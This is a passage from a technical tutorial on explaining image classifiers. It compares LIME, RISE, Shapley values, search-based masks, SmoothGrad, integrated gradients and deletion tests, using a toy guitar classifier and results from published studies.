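The kernel width, 0.25, controls how quickly the weight falls. A copy that keeps 90% of its superpixels has a weight of 0.98, one that keeps half has 0.50, and one that keeps 10% has 0.02. With 100 superpixels, however, about 96% of the copies keep between 40 and 60, because LIME decides whether to keep each superpixel by a separate coin toss. "Local" in LIME's full name, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, therefore refers to photographs with about half their superpixels replaced.

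Ribeiro and colleagues defined the explanation more generally, as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier f, and Ω penalises surrogates that are too complicated for a person to read. In the LIME paper's image experiments, Ω allowed at most K = 10 superpixels with non-zero weights. Lasso chose these superpixels, and ordinary least squares then set their weights. By default, the LIME software instead uses ridge regression, which keeps all the superpixels and shrinks their weights slightly.

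The 2016 paper also makes the copies differently from the software. It greys out the hidden superpixels and measures proximity by L2 distance. It draws the number of visible superpixels at random before choosing which to show, so nearly complete and nearly empty photographs are as common as half-complete ones. Two people who report using "LIME" may therefore have fitted their surrogates to quite different sets of images.

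### Fitting the toy classifier

With the fretboard and the pickups as the two superpixels, there are only four possible masks. Suppose that all four have equal weight. The least-squares weight of the fretboard is then the average output with the fretboard visible minus the average output with it hidden:

w_1 = (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5

The pickups get the same weight, and the constant is 0.25.

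| Fretboard | Pickups | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 | 1.25 |
| visible | hidden | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | visible | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | hidden | 0 | 0.25 |

LIME finds the redundant evidence because some masks hide both parts at once. But the surrogate is wrong by 0.25 on every mask, and for the complete photograph it predicts 1.25, an impossible probability. It accounts for two thirds of the variance in the classifier's output (R² = 0.67), and more samples wouldn't help, since these are all the possible masks. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) states that LIME's explanations are meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the original model well. The LIME package computes R² for every explanation, but the usual picture of highlighted patches doesn't show it.

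The default proximity weights would change the answer. With only two superpixels, the copy that hides both has a weight of about 0.0003, so the surrogate's fit depends almost entirely on the other three masks, where the output is always 1. Each part then gets a score of about 0.001, and LIME misses the evidence just as a single occlusion does. Adding 98 superpixels that don't affect the classifier's output would bring both scores back to nearly 0.5, because hiding one more superpixel would then hardly change a copy's weight.

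### Back to the guitar photograph

Ribeiro and colleagues made a separate map for each of Inception's top three answers. Each map shows the superpixels with positive weights for that class and greys out the rest. They found the highlighted regions "quite natural to humans", and from the map for "electric guitar" they concluded that the fretboard had caused the network's mistake. They argued that such an explanation can increase trust in the network even when its answer is wrong, because it shows that the mistake is reasonable.

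The map supports the weaker claim that showing the fretboard raised the probability of "electric guitar". Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the fretboard may explain why the network predicted a guitar but not why it predicted the wrong kind.

One way to test the explanation is to hide only the fretboard and see whether "acoustic guitar" becomes the most probable class. LIME can also explain the difference between the two probabilities. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, apart from sampling noise and a small effect of ridge regression, LIME's weights for a sum of models equal the sums of its weights for each model. The "acoustic guitar" weights can therefore be subtracted from the "electric guitar" weights, provided that both maps use the same superpixels and altered copies of the image, and keep all the superpixels. A large positive difference for the fretboard would support the explanation.

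That result would still come from only one photograph. If fretboards generally cause this mistake, hiding them should also correct the network's label on other acoustic guitars that it labels "electric". There is no known correct explanation of Inception's prediction to compare with the map. The wolf-and-husky classifier in the same paper does have one, because the researchers deliberately trained it to rely on snow.

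### The choice of patches

LIME can assign importance only to the patches, or superpixels, produced by the segmentation algorithm. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, measured how this affects explanations for microscope images of blood cells. They trained a 50-layer network to detect malaria, with 96.4% accuracy on test images, and hand-marked the area that showed the infection. For 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, they compared this area with LIME's top superpixel by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered.

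| Segmentation algorithm | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 |

The classifier was the same in every row, so the differences come from the patches. But Schallner and colleagues had tuned every algorithm except default quickshift to maximise this overlap. The table shows how well a patch can be made to fit a parasite, but it doesn't establish that compact watershed reveals more about the network's reasoning. The researchers warn that compact watershed's small, even patches might do worse on large or irregular features.

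Dividing a relevant region into more superpixels can also reduce its total weight. Garreau and Mardaoui studied an artificial detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is bright. When the shape fell across p superpixels, each got a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). A single superpixel containing the whole shape therefore gets about 1, while four superpixels get about 0.125 each, or 0.5 in total, even though the detector and the image are the same.

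Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) write in *LIMEcraft* that automatic segmentation has particular trouble with overlapping objects, noise and patterns such as zebra stripes. Their tool lets the user outline an object by hand before the software divides it further. This keeps the object and its background in separate patches, but the explanation then depends partly on the user's idea of what belongs together.

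### The replacement colour

With the default replacement, hiding a patch removes its texture but keeps its average colour, so a uniformly black pickup stays black. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula shows that if a patch looks much like its replacement, its weight can be near zero even when the patch is important. Superpixel algorithms make the problem worse because they group pixels of similar colour, and replacing such a region with its average colour changes it little.

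Filling a region with a fixed colour such as grey removes more of the content, but the altered photographs look less like the training images. A network may react to the edges of the grey patches as well as to the missing content. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon".

Inpainting fills each gap with realistic content generated from the surroundings. This avoids artificial edges, but it can also restore the evidence that was removed. If a guitar's fretboard is removed, for example, the program may well paint another one between the body and the headstock. The classifier's output would then stay the same, and the fretboard would appear not to matter.

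### Runs that disagree

Because LIME chooses its masks at random, two runs on the same photograph can give different maps. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods respond to their settings, found that LIME's maps often changed with the random seed and the number of masked copies. Adversarially trained classifiers did not consistently give steadier maps. The study suggests that these classifiers resist small changes to individual pixels but not the loss of whole patches.

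*Inpainting Insights* (2026) measured the disagreement by running LIME ten times on each of 100 images. Agreement between runs on the order of the ten most important superpixels was 0.889, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means identical rankings. Two versions of LIME that use inpainting to make realistic replacements scored 0.852 and 0.723. The order was therefore fairly stable with ordinary LIME and somewhat less stable with inpainting.

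These figures apply to a fixed segmentation, as does the consistency measure in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which averages the rank correlation over every pair of runs. However, the LIME package also draws a new seed for the segmentation unless the user sets one. *GLIME* (2023) fixed that seed to isolate the effect of the masks, so the same photograph always produced the same patches. Users who keep the default settings may see more variation than these tests measured.

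Sampling becomes harder as the number of superpixels grows. With only a handful, some random copies of the image keep the object and others lose it, so the classifier's output varies and the surrogate can fit that variation. With hundreds, nearly every copy loses about half of the object. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) shows that the output varies less between copies as superpixels are added, which makes their weights hard to tell apart. Yet an image often needs tens or even hundreds of superpixels to follow the borders of objects, so the user has to trade a closer fit to the object against weights that stand out from the noise.

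### Properties that patches cannot express

Some classifiers rely on properties of the whole image rather than of any one patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose behaviour can't be explained by the presence or absence of superpixels. With the default replacement, every hidden patch keeps its average sepia colour, so the output hardly changes and all the weights would be close to zero. With grey replacements, every patch might get a little credit for its share of the sepia, and the map would highlight regions even though the model was responding to colour.

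Even when the evidence lies in one region, covering it with a patch doesn't show which of its properties matters. Hryniewska and colleagues therefore let users change a region's colour, shape or position and run the classifier again. They tried this on a photograph of a mole, using a network that sorted skin lesions into seven classes with 64.6% accuracy. The network originally classified the lesion as a harmless mole, with a probability of 54.8%. After they changed the lesion's colour, it predicted "benign keratosis", another harmless growth, with a probability of 99.8%. After they enlarged the lesion, it predicted "melanoma" with a probability of 52.9%.

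A LIME map of the lesion would have looked much the same whether the network relied on colour or on size. The edits distinguish the two, though only for one photograph and a fairly inaccurate network. The user also has to guess which properties are worth changing.

### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE to avoid superpixels altogether. It starts with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and turns each cell on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to cover the photograph, with smooth transitions between cells, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Multiplying the photograph by this mask darkens some regions to black and leaves others visible. After N masks, the importance of pixel i is

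R_i = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ_j f(x ⊙ M_j) · M_j(i)

where M_j(i) is the brightness of mask j at pixel i, E[M] is its average value, f is the class probability and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that, apart from the smooth transitions, this is simply the average prediction over the masks that show the pixel.

The coarse grid avoids switching individual pixels on and off, which could change the classifier's answer in the same way as an adversarial attack. Masking each pixel separately would also create 2^50,176 possible masks, compared with 2^49 for the grid before shifting. Even with the grid, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph for VGG-16 and 8,000 for a 50-layer residual network, and some maps still had noisy backgrounds.

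In one example from the RISE paper, a residual network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. The paper suggests that the training data may have contained few black sheep, which one could check by counting them.

A pixel can have a high value in a RISE map even if it contributed nothing to the output, so only the differences within a map are informative. On the toy classifier, the average output is 1 when the fretboard is visible, and it is also 1 when the pickups are visible. An input that the classifier ignores still gets 0.75, the average output over all the masks.

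RISE did better than LIME and the sliding square in its own paper's tests, which removed or revealed pixels in ranked order. For the residual network, the average probability during removal (lower is better) was 0.108 with RISE, 0.122 with LIME and 0.142 with the square. But RISE ran the classifier 8,000 times per photograph and LIME 1,000 times, so part of RISE's lead may come from the larger number of samples.

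*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes Transformer Input Sampling, a variant for vision transformers that gives the network a random subset of its patch tokens instead of darkening pixels. This suits transformers because they can process a shorter list of tokens, whereas a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. For an image, the method starts from a baseline, adds the patches one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the output. A patch's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the toy classifier, whichever part is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

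Whatever order the parts are added in, the changes in output add up to the total change, so Shapley values always satisfy completeness, while LIME's weights may not. For example, if the output is 1 when any of three parts is present and 0 otherwise, each part has a Shapley value of 1/3. LIME with equally weighted masks would give each part a weight of 0.25, for a total of 0.75.

Going through every order is impossible for more than a few patches, so software has to approximate, most directly by drawing random orders and averaging the changes. One order of 100 patches takes about 100 runs of the classifier, so the 1,000 runs that LIME uses would cover only ten orders. Bau notes that Shapley values work best for models with few variables, but Lundberg and Lee, who proposed the widely used version SHAP in 2017, argue that they are usable for larger models.

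Neither Shapley values nor LIME's weights show whether either of two patches is enough alone or both are needed. The table gives the credit each of two inputs receives at (1, 1) when all masks have equal weight.

| Method | Either input is enough: min(x_1 + x_2, 1) | Both are necessary: min(x_1, x_2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one input at a time | 0 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

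Hiding one input at a time is enough to distinguish the two classifiers, so this crude test is a useful addition to a LIME or Shapley map. If two patches have high weights but hiding either one alone does not change the output, they are probably substitutes.

### Optimised masks and search

Petsiuk and colleagues mention a method by Fong and Vedaldi that, instead of averaging over random masks, uses backpropagation to learn the mask with the greatest effect on the output. The method alters the image, but it also needs access to the network's derivatives. The search needs a limit or penalty on the masked area, because covering the whole photograph would usually greatly lower the score. The mask must also be smooth, or the search may find an adversarial pattern instead of the evidence for the class.

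The result depends on whether the method searches for the smallest mask that destroys the score or the smallest region that preserves it. For the toy classifier, the mask has to cover both the fretboard and the pickups, but either one alone is enough to preserve the score.

Search-based methods look for such regions without derivatives. A greedy search starts from an empty image and repeatedly reveals the patch that raises the class probability most. It can go wrong at the start if two patches matter only in combination, because neither raises the probability alone. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, propose a method named TRACE that tests whole combinations:

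1. Draw many random masks that each show exactly k patches.
2. Run the classifier on each masked photograph and keep the masks with the highest class probability.
3. Make the patches that appear often in those masks more likely in the next round.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, return the best mask found.

A greedy search can then start from this mask and rank the remaining patches. Gu and colleagues tested this combination on ImageNet photographs divided into 64 patches. They measured the classifier's average probability as patches were revealed in ranked order. For photographs that a 101-layer residual network had classified correctly, this average was 0.841 with greedy search alone and 0.848 with the combination, while the total number of classifier runs fell from about 4,080 to 3,730. With CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained on images and captions, the average probability rose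 from 0.843 to 0.868.

Despite this gain, TRACE did worse in the opposite test, in which the researchers removed patches from the residual network's photographs in ranked order. The average probability was 0.142 with TRACE and 0.130 without it, and lower is better. This fits how TRACE chose its masks, since the main experiments scored only how well the visible patches preserved the prediction. One group of patches can be enough for a prediction even when another group is also enough.

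TRACE users must choose k in advance, and because the search is random, repeated runs can return different masks. On the toy classifier with k = 1, TRACE would return either the fretboard or the pickups, each with a perfect score of 1, and the mask would not show that the other existed.

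## When gradient and perturbation methods give the same answer

On the toy classifier at (1, 1), integrated gradients and LIME with equally weighted masks give the same answer, although LIME never computes a derivative. The plain gradient also matches the result of hiding one part at a time. Theorists have shown that some of these matches hold far beyond the toy classifier.

### Averaging slopes and fitting a line

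Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input, with a variant of LIME that they call continuous LIME, or C-LIME. C-LIME makes the same noisy copies, records only the classifier's output for each one, and fits a linear model to those outputs. They proved that the two methods have the same expected output:

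SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

Here a is a noisy copy of the input x, drawn from a Gaussian with mean x and covariance matrix Σ, and cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each input value with the output. If every pixel gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the attribution for pixel i is cov(a_i, f(a)) / σ². So a pixel gets a high attribution if the output tends to be higher in copies where the noise brightened that pixel.

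The proof is short for a single input. Let p be the density of the noisy copies, a bell curve centred on x. SmoothGrad's expected output is the average slope, ∫ f′(a) p(a) da. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p and gives −∫ f(a) p′(a) da, because the bell curve falls to 0 at both ends. The slope of the bell curve is p′(a) = −(a − x)/σ² · p(a), so

E[f′(a)] = E[(a − x) · f(a)] / σ² = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

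This identity is Stein's lemma. It replaces an average of derivatives with an average of outputs.

C-LIME looks for the line b + w(a − x) that minimises the average squared error, E[(f(a) − b − w(a − x))²]. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is 0:

E[(a − x) · (f(a) − b − w(a − x))] = 0

The term with b disappears because a − x is 0 on average, and the average of (a − x)² is σ². This leaves w = E[(a − x) · f(a)] / σ², the same expression as before.

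The two methods agree for a single ReLU at x = 0. Half the noisy copies fall where its slope is 0 and half where it is 1, so the average slope is 0.5. The fitted line has slope E[a · max(0, a)]/σ², where a is the added noise and σ² is its variance. The expectation is σ²/2, so this slope is also 0.5.

### What the theorem requires

For the two methods to agree, the function must have no jumps. A step function that outputs 0 below x and 1 above it has a slope of 0 everywhere except at the step, so SmoothGrad returns 0. But the best-fitting line has a slope of 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.80 for σ = 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues require only that the function have a derivative almost everywhere, which is true of the step function, so their condition is too weak. ReLU networks meet the stricter condition because their outputs have kinks but no jumps.

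C-LIME also differs from the LIME used on photographs. It adds Gaussian noise to every input number, whereas LIME switches whole superpixels on and off. It gives all noisy copies equal weight, because Gaussian noise already keeps most of them near the original, and it has no penalty for complicated surrogates. With a ridge penalty λ and independent noise of variance σ², Agarwal and colleagues' formula multiplies every surrogate coefficient by σ²/(σ² + λ), which shrinks the map without changing the ranking of the pixels.

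The theorem describes the average over unlimited copies. In the experiments, the two methods' explanations nearly matched after about 100 copies, but the data sets were small tables with 2, 11 and 15 features. The network was also small, with two hidden layers of ten units each. The bounds on the number of copies suggest that photographs would need many more. SmoothGrad's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while C-LIME's grows slightly faster than the number of inputs itself.

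C-LIME needs far more queries than SmoothGrad needs gradients, because one backward pass returns a derivative for every input number while one query returns a single output. For an image made of 150,528 numbers, C-LIME has to fit 150,528 weights and a constant, so without a regularization penalty it needs at least 150,529 queries to have a unique solution. SmoothGrad typically uses 50 gradients. Someone without access to a network's derivatives could in principle obtain its SmoothGrad map, but only with a very large number of queries.

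The shared formula gives both methods a stability guarantee. If the gradient is never longer than G, then moving the input by a distance D changes the expected map by at most G·D/(2σ). For the toy classifier, G is √2. With σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the map by at most 0.14, whereas both entries of the plain gradient jump from 1 to 0 as the sum of the inputs crosses 1. More noise makes the map steadier, but the map then describes a wider region around the photograph.

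### LIME and integrated gradients

Ordinary LIME, with its superpixels, has a different relative among the gradient methods. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME returns for a linear model, in which the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Apart from sampling noise and a small effect of the ridge penalty, the coefficient of superpixel j is

β_j = Σ λ_u · (ξ_u − ξ̄_u), summed over the pixels u in the superpixel

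where λ_u is the model's weight for the pixel, ξ_u its value in the photograph and ξ̄_u its value in the replacement. Suppose a superpixel has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −1. With a black replacement, its coefficient is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.3. With LIME's default replacement, the average value of 0.7, it is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × (−0.2) = 0.6. If both weights were 2, the default would give 2 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0. LIME would then miss a superpixel that the model uses only for its average brightness.

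The kernel width doesn't appear in the formula, so for a linear model, LIME gives the same result however heavily it weights copies close to the original.

A deep network isn't linear, but a linear model can approximate it. Garreau and Mardaoui used the average gradient along the straight line between the photograph and the replacement image as the linear model's weights. With these weights, the formula gives each superpixel the sum over its pixels of average gradient times distance from the replacement. This equals integrated gradients with the replacement image as the baseline, summed over each of LIME's superpixels.

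They tested the approximation by computing both kinds of explanation for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 1,000 larger photographs from the ImageNet challenge. They used 20 gradients per image and compared the two lists of superpixels with the highest positive values using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one.

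| Network | Images | Layers | Jaccard, top 5 | Jaccard, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

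With 60 superpixels, two random lists of five would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. The 0.35 for InceptionV3 is far higher, and corresponds to roughly two or three shared superpixels out of five. The values matched less well than the lists. The decline from 0.99 to 0.71 on CIFAR-10 is better evidence that the match weakens as networks become more complex, because the networks for the larger photographs differ from the others in many ways besides depth.

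The two methods can differ because integrated gradients fades all the superpixels together, while LIME switches them on and off independently. Take a classifier with four superpixels, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and the output

f = x_1·x_2·x_3 + 0.3·x_4

The first three superpixels matter only in combination. Integrated gradients assigns 1/3 to each of them and 0.3 to x_4, so x_4 ranks last. LIME with equally weighted masks assigns 0.25 to each of the first three and 0.3 to x_4, so x_4 ranks first. Both results follow from the methods' definitions.

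Gradient and perturbation methods don't agree at all for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its output changes only in jumps, so integrated gradients gives 0 everywhere, but LIME still works.

### Six methods on the toy classifier

The table compares six methods on the toy classifier at (1, 1). The baseline and the replacement are both (0, 0), and LIME's masks have equal weight.

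| Method | Inputs used | Derivatives? | Credit for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) only | yes | 0 |
| Occlusion, one part at a time | (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) | no | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian cloud around (1, 1) | yes | 0.08 |
| Continuous LIME, σ = 0.5 | the same Gaussian cloud | no | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | yes | 0.5 |
| LIME | all four on-off combinations | no | 0.5 |

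Each result appears both with and without derivatives. The differences come from the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs that a method covers. The size and shape of this set can matter more than whether the method uses derivatives.

Increasing the noise enlarges the neighbourhood and raises the credit each part receives. SmoothGrad and continuous LIME both give each part 0.24 with σ = 1 and 0.36 with σ = 2, and the result approaches 0.5 as the noise grows further. LIME's default proximity weights lower the credit to almost 0 because they shrink its neighbourhood.

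Occlusion shows why shape matters. It removes a part just as completely as LIME does, but never both parts at once.

These numbers are comparable only because each input lies 1 away from the baseline. The gradient, SmoothGrad and continuous LIME return slopes, whereas integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion return changes in the output. At a distance of 1, a slope and the change it produces are the same number. In the investment example, the slopes and changes don't even give the same ranking.

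### Explanation as approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turned the role of the neighbourhood into a general framework. They describe an explanation as the simple model g that best imitates the classifier f over a chosen neighbourhood Z of the input x_0:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x_0, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

Here ξ is the random alteration and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. When g is linear, changing only Z and ℓ gives eight methods: the six in the table, gradient times input, and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to masked copies of the image.

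For the gradient methods, ℓ compares slopes instead of outputs. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, and the slope with the smallest average squared distance from a set of slopes is their mean. Over a Gaussian cloud, that mean is SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the cloud shrinks. Averaging the slope with respect to each pixel's brightness multiplier, over copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to normal, gives integrated gradients. Narrowing the range to copies close to normal brightness gives gradient times input.

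The framework also explains which methods resemble each other. For a linear model, the gradient, SmoothGrad and continuous LIME return the model's weights, while the framework's other five methods return the weights times the inputs. Han and colleagues found the same division in a network with three hidden layers, trained to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 economic and health measures. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave results similar to those of LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, while the plain gradient resembled SmoothGrad.

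They recommend that users with continuous data choose a method that recovers the weights of a linear model. This suits someone who wants to know how sensitive the output is to each input. If the goal is to divide the output among the inputs, the right answer is each weight multiplied by its input, so a method's failure to return the weights alone is no reason to reject it.

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If even the best linear model has an error of at least d somewhere, then any linear explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, has an error of at least d in another. For the toy classifier with inputs between 0 and 1, d is 0.25. The gradient at (1, 1) corresponds to a constant output of 1, which is exactly right nearby but wrong by 1 at (0, 0). LIME's surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.25 in that range, but it is wrong by 0.25 at (1, 1),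 the input it is supposed to explain.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines the same limitation in terms of how much a user learns about a classifier from an explanation at one point. The common methods are uninformative if the user makes no assumptions about the classifier, or only weak ones. They become informative if the user can assume that the classifier is simple or robust. For example, a gradient of 0 at a point rules out a strong effect further away only if the gradient cannot change quickly.

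Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit the framework, so it can't explain when Grad-CAM and LIME should agree.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They considered results to disagree when the top features, their order, or their signs differed. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

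The team then measured agreement on an 18-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions of a photograph almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, both gradient methods, was 0.001.

The contrast fits the framework, because LIME and KernelSHAP fit linear models to the same kind of masked copy, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad use different neighbourhoods and measure different quantities. But part of the contrast arises because Krishna and colleagues compared the perturbation methods on predefined image regions and the gradient methods on single pixels, where noise can easily change the ranking.

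Their data on criminal defendants, with only seven features, avoid this problem. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found the same split in networks that used brain scans. Integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated at about 0.96 or more, whereas the plain gradient had either no correlation or a slightly negative one with both (−0.35 with integrated gradients in one case).

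Grad-CAM and LIME often agree only partly. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on images of thick blood smears. The areas that Grad-CAM and LIME highlighted had an average overlap of 0.63 (shared area divided by total area covered). The overlap was 0.57 for Grad-CAM and SHAP and 0.54 for LIME and SHAP. For one detected parasite, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge of the picture. Someone using only LIME would have had no reason to suspect the artefact, because LIME highlighted the parasite's cytoplasm. SHAP spread its values over a wide area.

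Changing the network can alter a map more than changing the method. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained a small network on top of each of six pretrained image networks to predict people's judgments of how authentic AI-generated pictures were. They trained ten versions per pretrained network and made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks squares of pixels in three sizes.

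Within one pretrained network, the ten versions' Grad-CAM maps had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, and their LIME maps between 0.76 and 0.88. Some of this stability is expected because the versions shared all their pretrained layers. Between different networks, Grad-CAM maps were at most moderately correlated, and LIME maps generally less so. The masking maps had average correlations near 0, except for 0.35 between two closely related networks. Several of the networks predicted the ratings about equally well even though their maps differed.

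Re Depaolini and Hasson also compared two perturbation methods on the same model, the average of all 60 trained versions. LIME's surrogate fitted fairly well, explaining about 60% to 70% of the variance in the model's output, but LIME's maps correlated with the masking maps at only about 0.5 to 0.6. LIME replaced a random selection of superpixels with the picture's average colour, while the masking method blacked out one square at a time, so the altered regions differed in both shape and colour.

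### What agreement is worth

Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct, since each makes its own assumptions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives the choice of baseline as an example.

This explains why a gradient map and a LIME map of the toy classifier disagree, but some disagreements are errors. Two LIME runs that differ only in their random seed rest on the same assumptions, so any difference between their maps is error. The same is true of two methods with the same theoretical output, such as SmoothGrad and continuous LIME. If their maps of a classifier without jumps differ, at least one of them needs more samples.

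Agreement between two methods adds no information when they compute the same thing. In a ReLU network without biases, brightening or dimming a photograph does not change the gradient, so integrated gradients with a black baseline is identical to gradient times input. It is more useful to compare methods that alter the image in different ways, such as occlusion, which hides one patch at a time, and LIME, which hides several regions at once. A difference between their results can reveal regions that substitute for each other.

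Few practitioners seem to have a systematic way to interpret disagreements between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

### Access, resolution and cost

Methods with similar results can have very different requirements. The costs below are for one map, with settings common in the literature.

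| Method | Access needed | Finest detail | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivatives at the pixels | pixel | 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | derivatives at the pixels | pixel | 50 gradients |
| Integrated gradients | derivatives at the pixels | pixel | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Grad-CAM | a late layer and its derivatives | 14 × 14 grid in VGG-16 | 1 partial backward pass |
| Occlusion | outputs | limited by the square | hundreds of queries |
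| LIME | outputs | superpixel | 1,000 queries |
| RISE | outputs | smoothed 7 × 7 grid | 4,000 to 8,000 queries |

Access to the model often determines whether to use a gradient or a perturbation method. If a company offers its classifier only through a web service that returns probabilities, an outsider can run LIME but not integrated gradients.

A perturbation method needs more queries to tell more regions apart, because each query returns only one output. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, ran LIME with 1,000 queries for 80 superpixels. For finer detail, the pixel-masking method of Re Depaolini and Hasson centred squares of three sizes on every pixel of a 224 × 224 image. This took 150,528 queries per network, and about two hours per image across all 60 trained versions.

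Measured times vary with the model and the settings. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that LIME took 28.63 seconds per satellite or aerial image, while layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs one modified backward pass, took 0.38 seconds. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that perturbation methods were up to about 500 times slower than gradient methods but not correspondingly better at locating objects.

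The number of runs somewhat overstates the difference in running time, because a gradient needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. *Less is More* (2025) timed both families on audio recordings using ImageBind, a network that handles several kinds of data. Integrated gradients took 2.18 seconds for 80 forward and 80 backward passes, and LIME took 10.10 seconds for 1,000 forward passes. LIME used 12.5 times as many forward passes but took less than five times as long.

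Garreau and Mardaoui's result suggests that someone with access to the weights of a small, smooth network could replace LIME with integrated gradients, computed from 20 gradients and summed over each superpixel. This would take less computation than LIME.

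## Tests that remove pixels or plant known evidence

If a network relies on the pixels that a map ranks highest, destroying those pixels should degrade its prediction faster than destroying others. The deletion test checks this automatically, so nobody has to judge whether the map looks right. That judgment can mislead, because a correct map of a bad classifier can look wrong.

### Removing the highest-ranked pixels first

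*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* set out a version of the test for colour photographs:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by the map for the class that the network predicts.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patch with random values and rerun the classifier.
3. Continue down the ranking for 100 steps, which replaces 15.7% of the image.
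4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps and all the images.

The result is the "area over the perturbation curve":

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ_k [f(x_0) − f(x_k)] ⟩, for k = 0, …, L

Here x_k is the image after k replacements, L is 100, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. A larger area means the score fell sooner.

We can try this on the toy classifier by adding a third input, a patch of background that the classifier ignores, and setting removed inputs to 0. Integrated gradients ranks the background last. Removing the inputs in that order gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the area is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Removing the background earlier gives outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and an area of 0.25. The plain gradient is 0 for all three inputs, so its ranking is random and its area averages 0.33.

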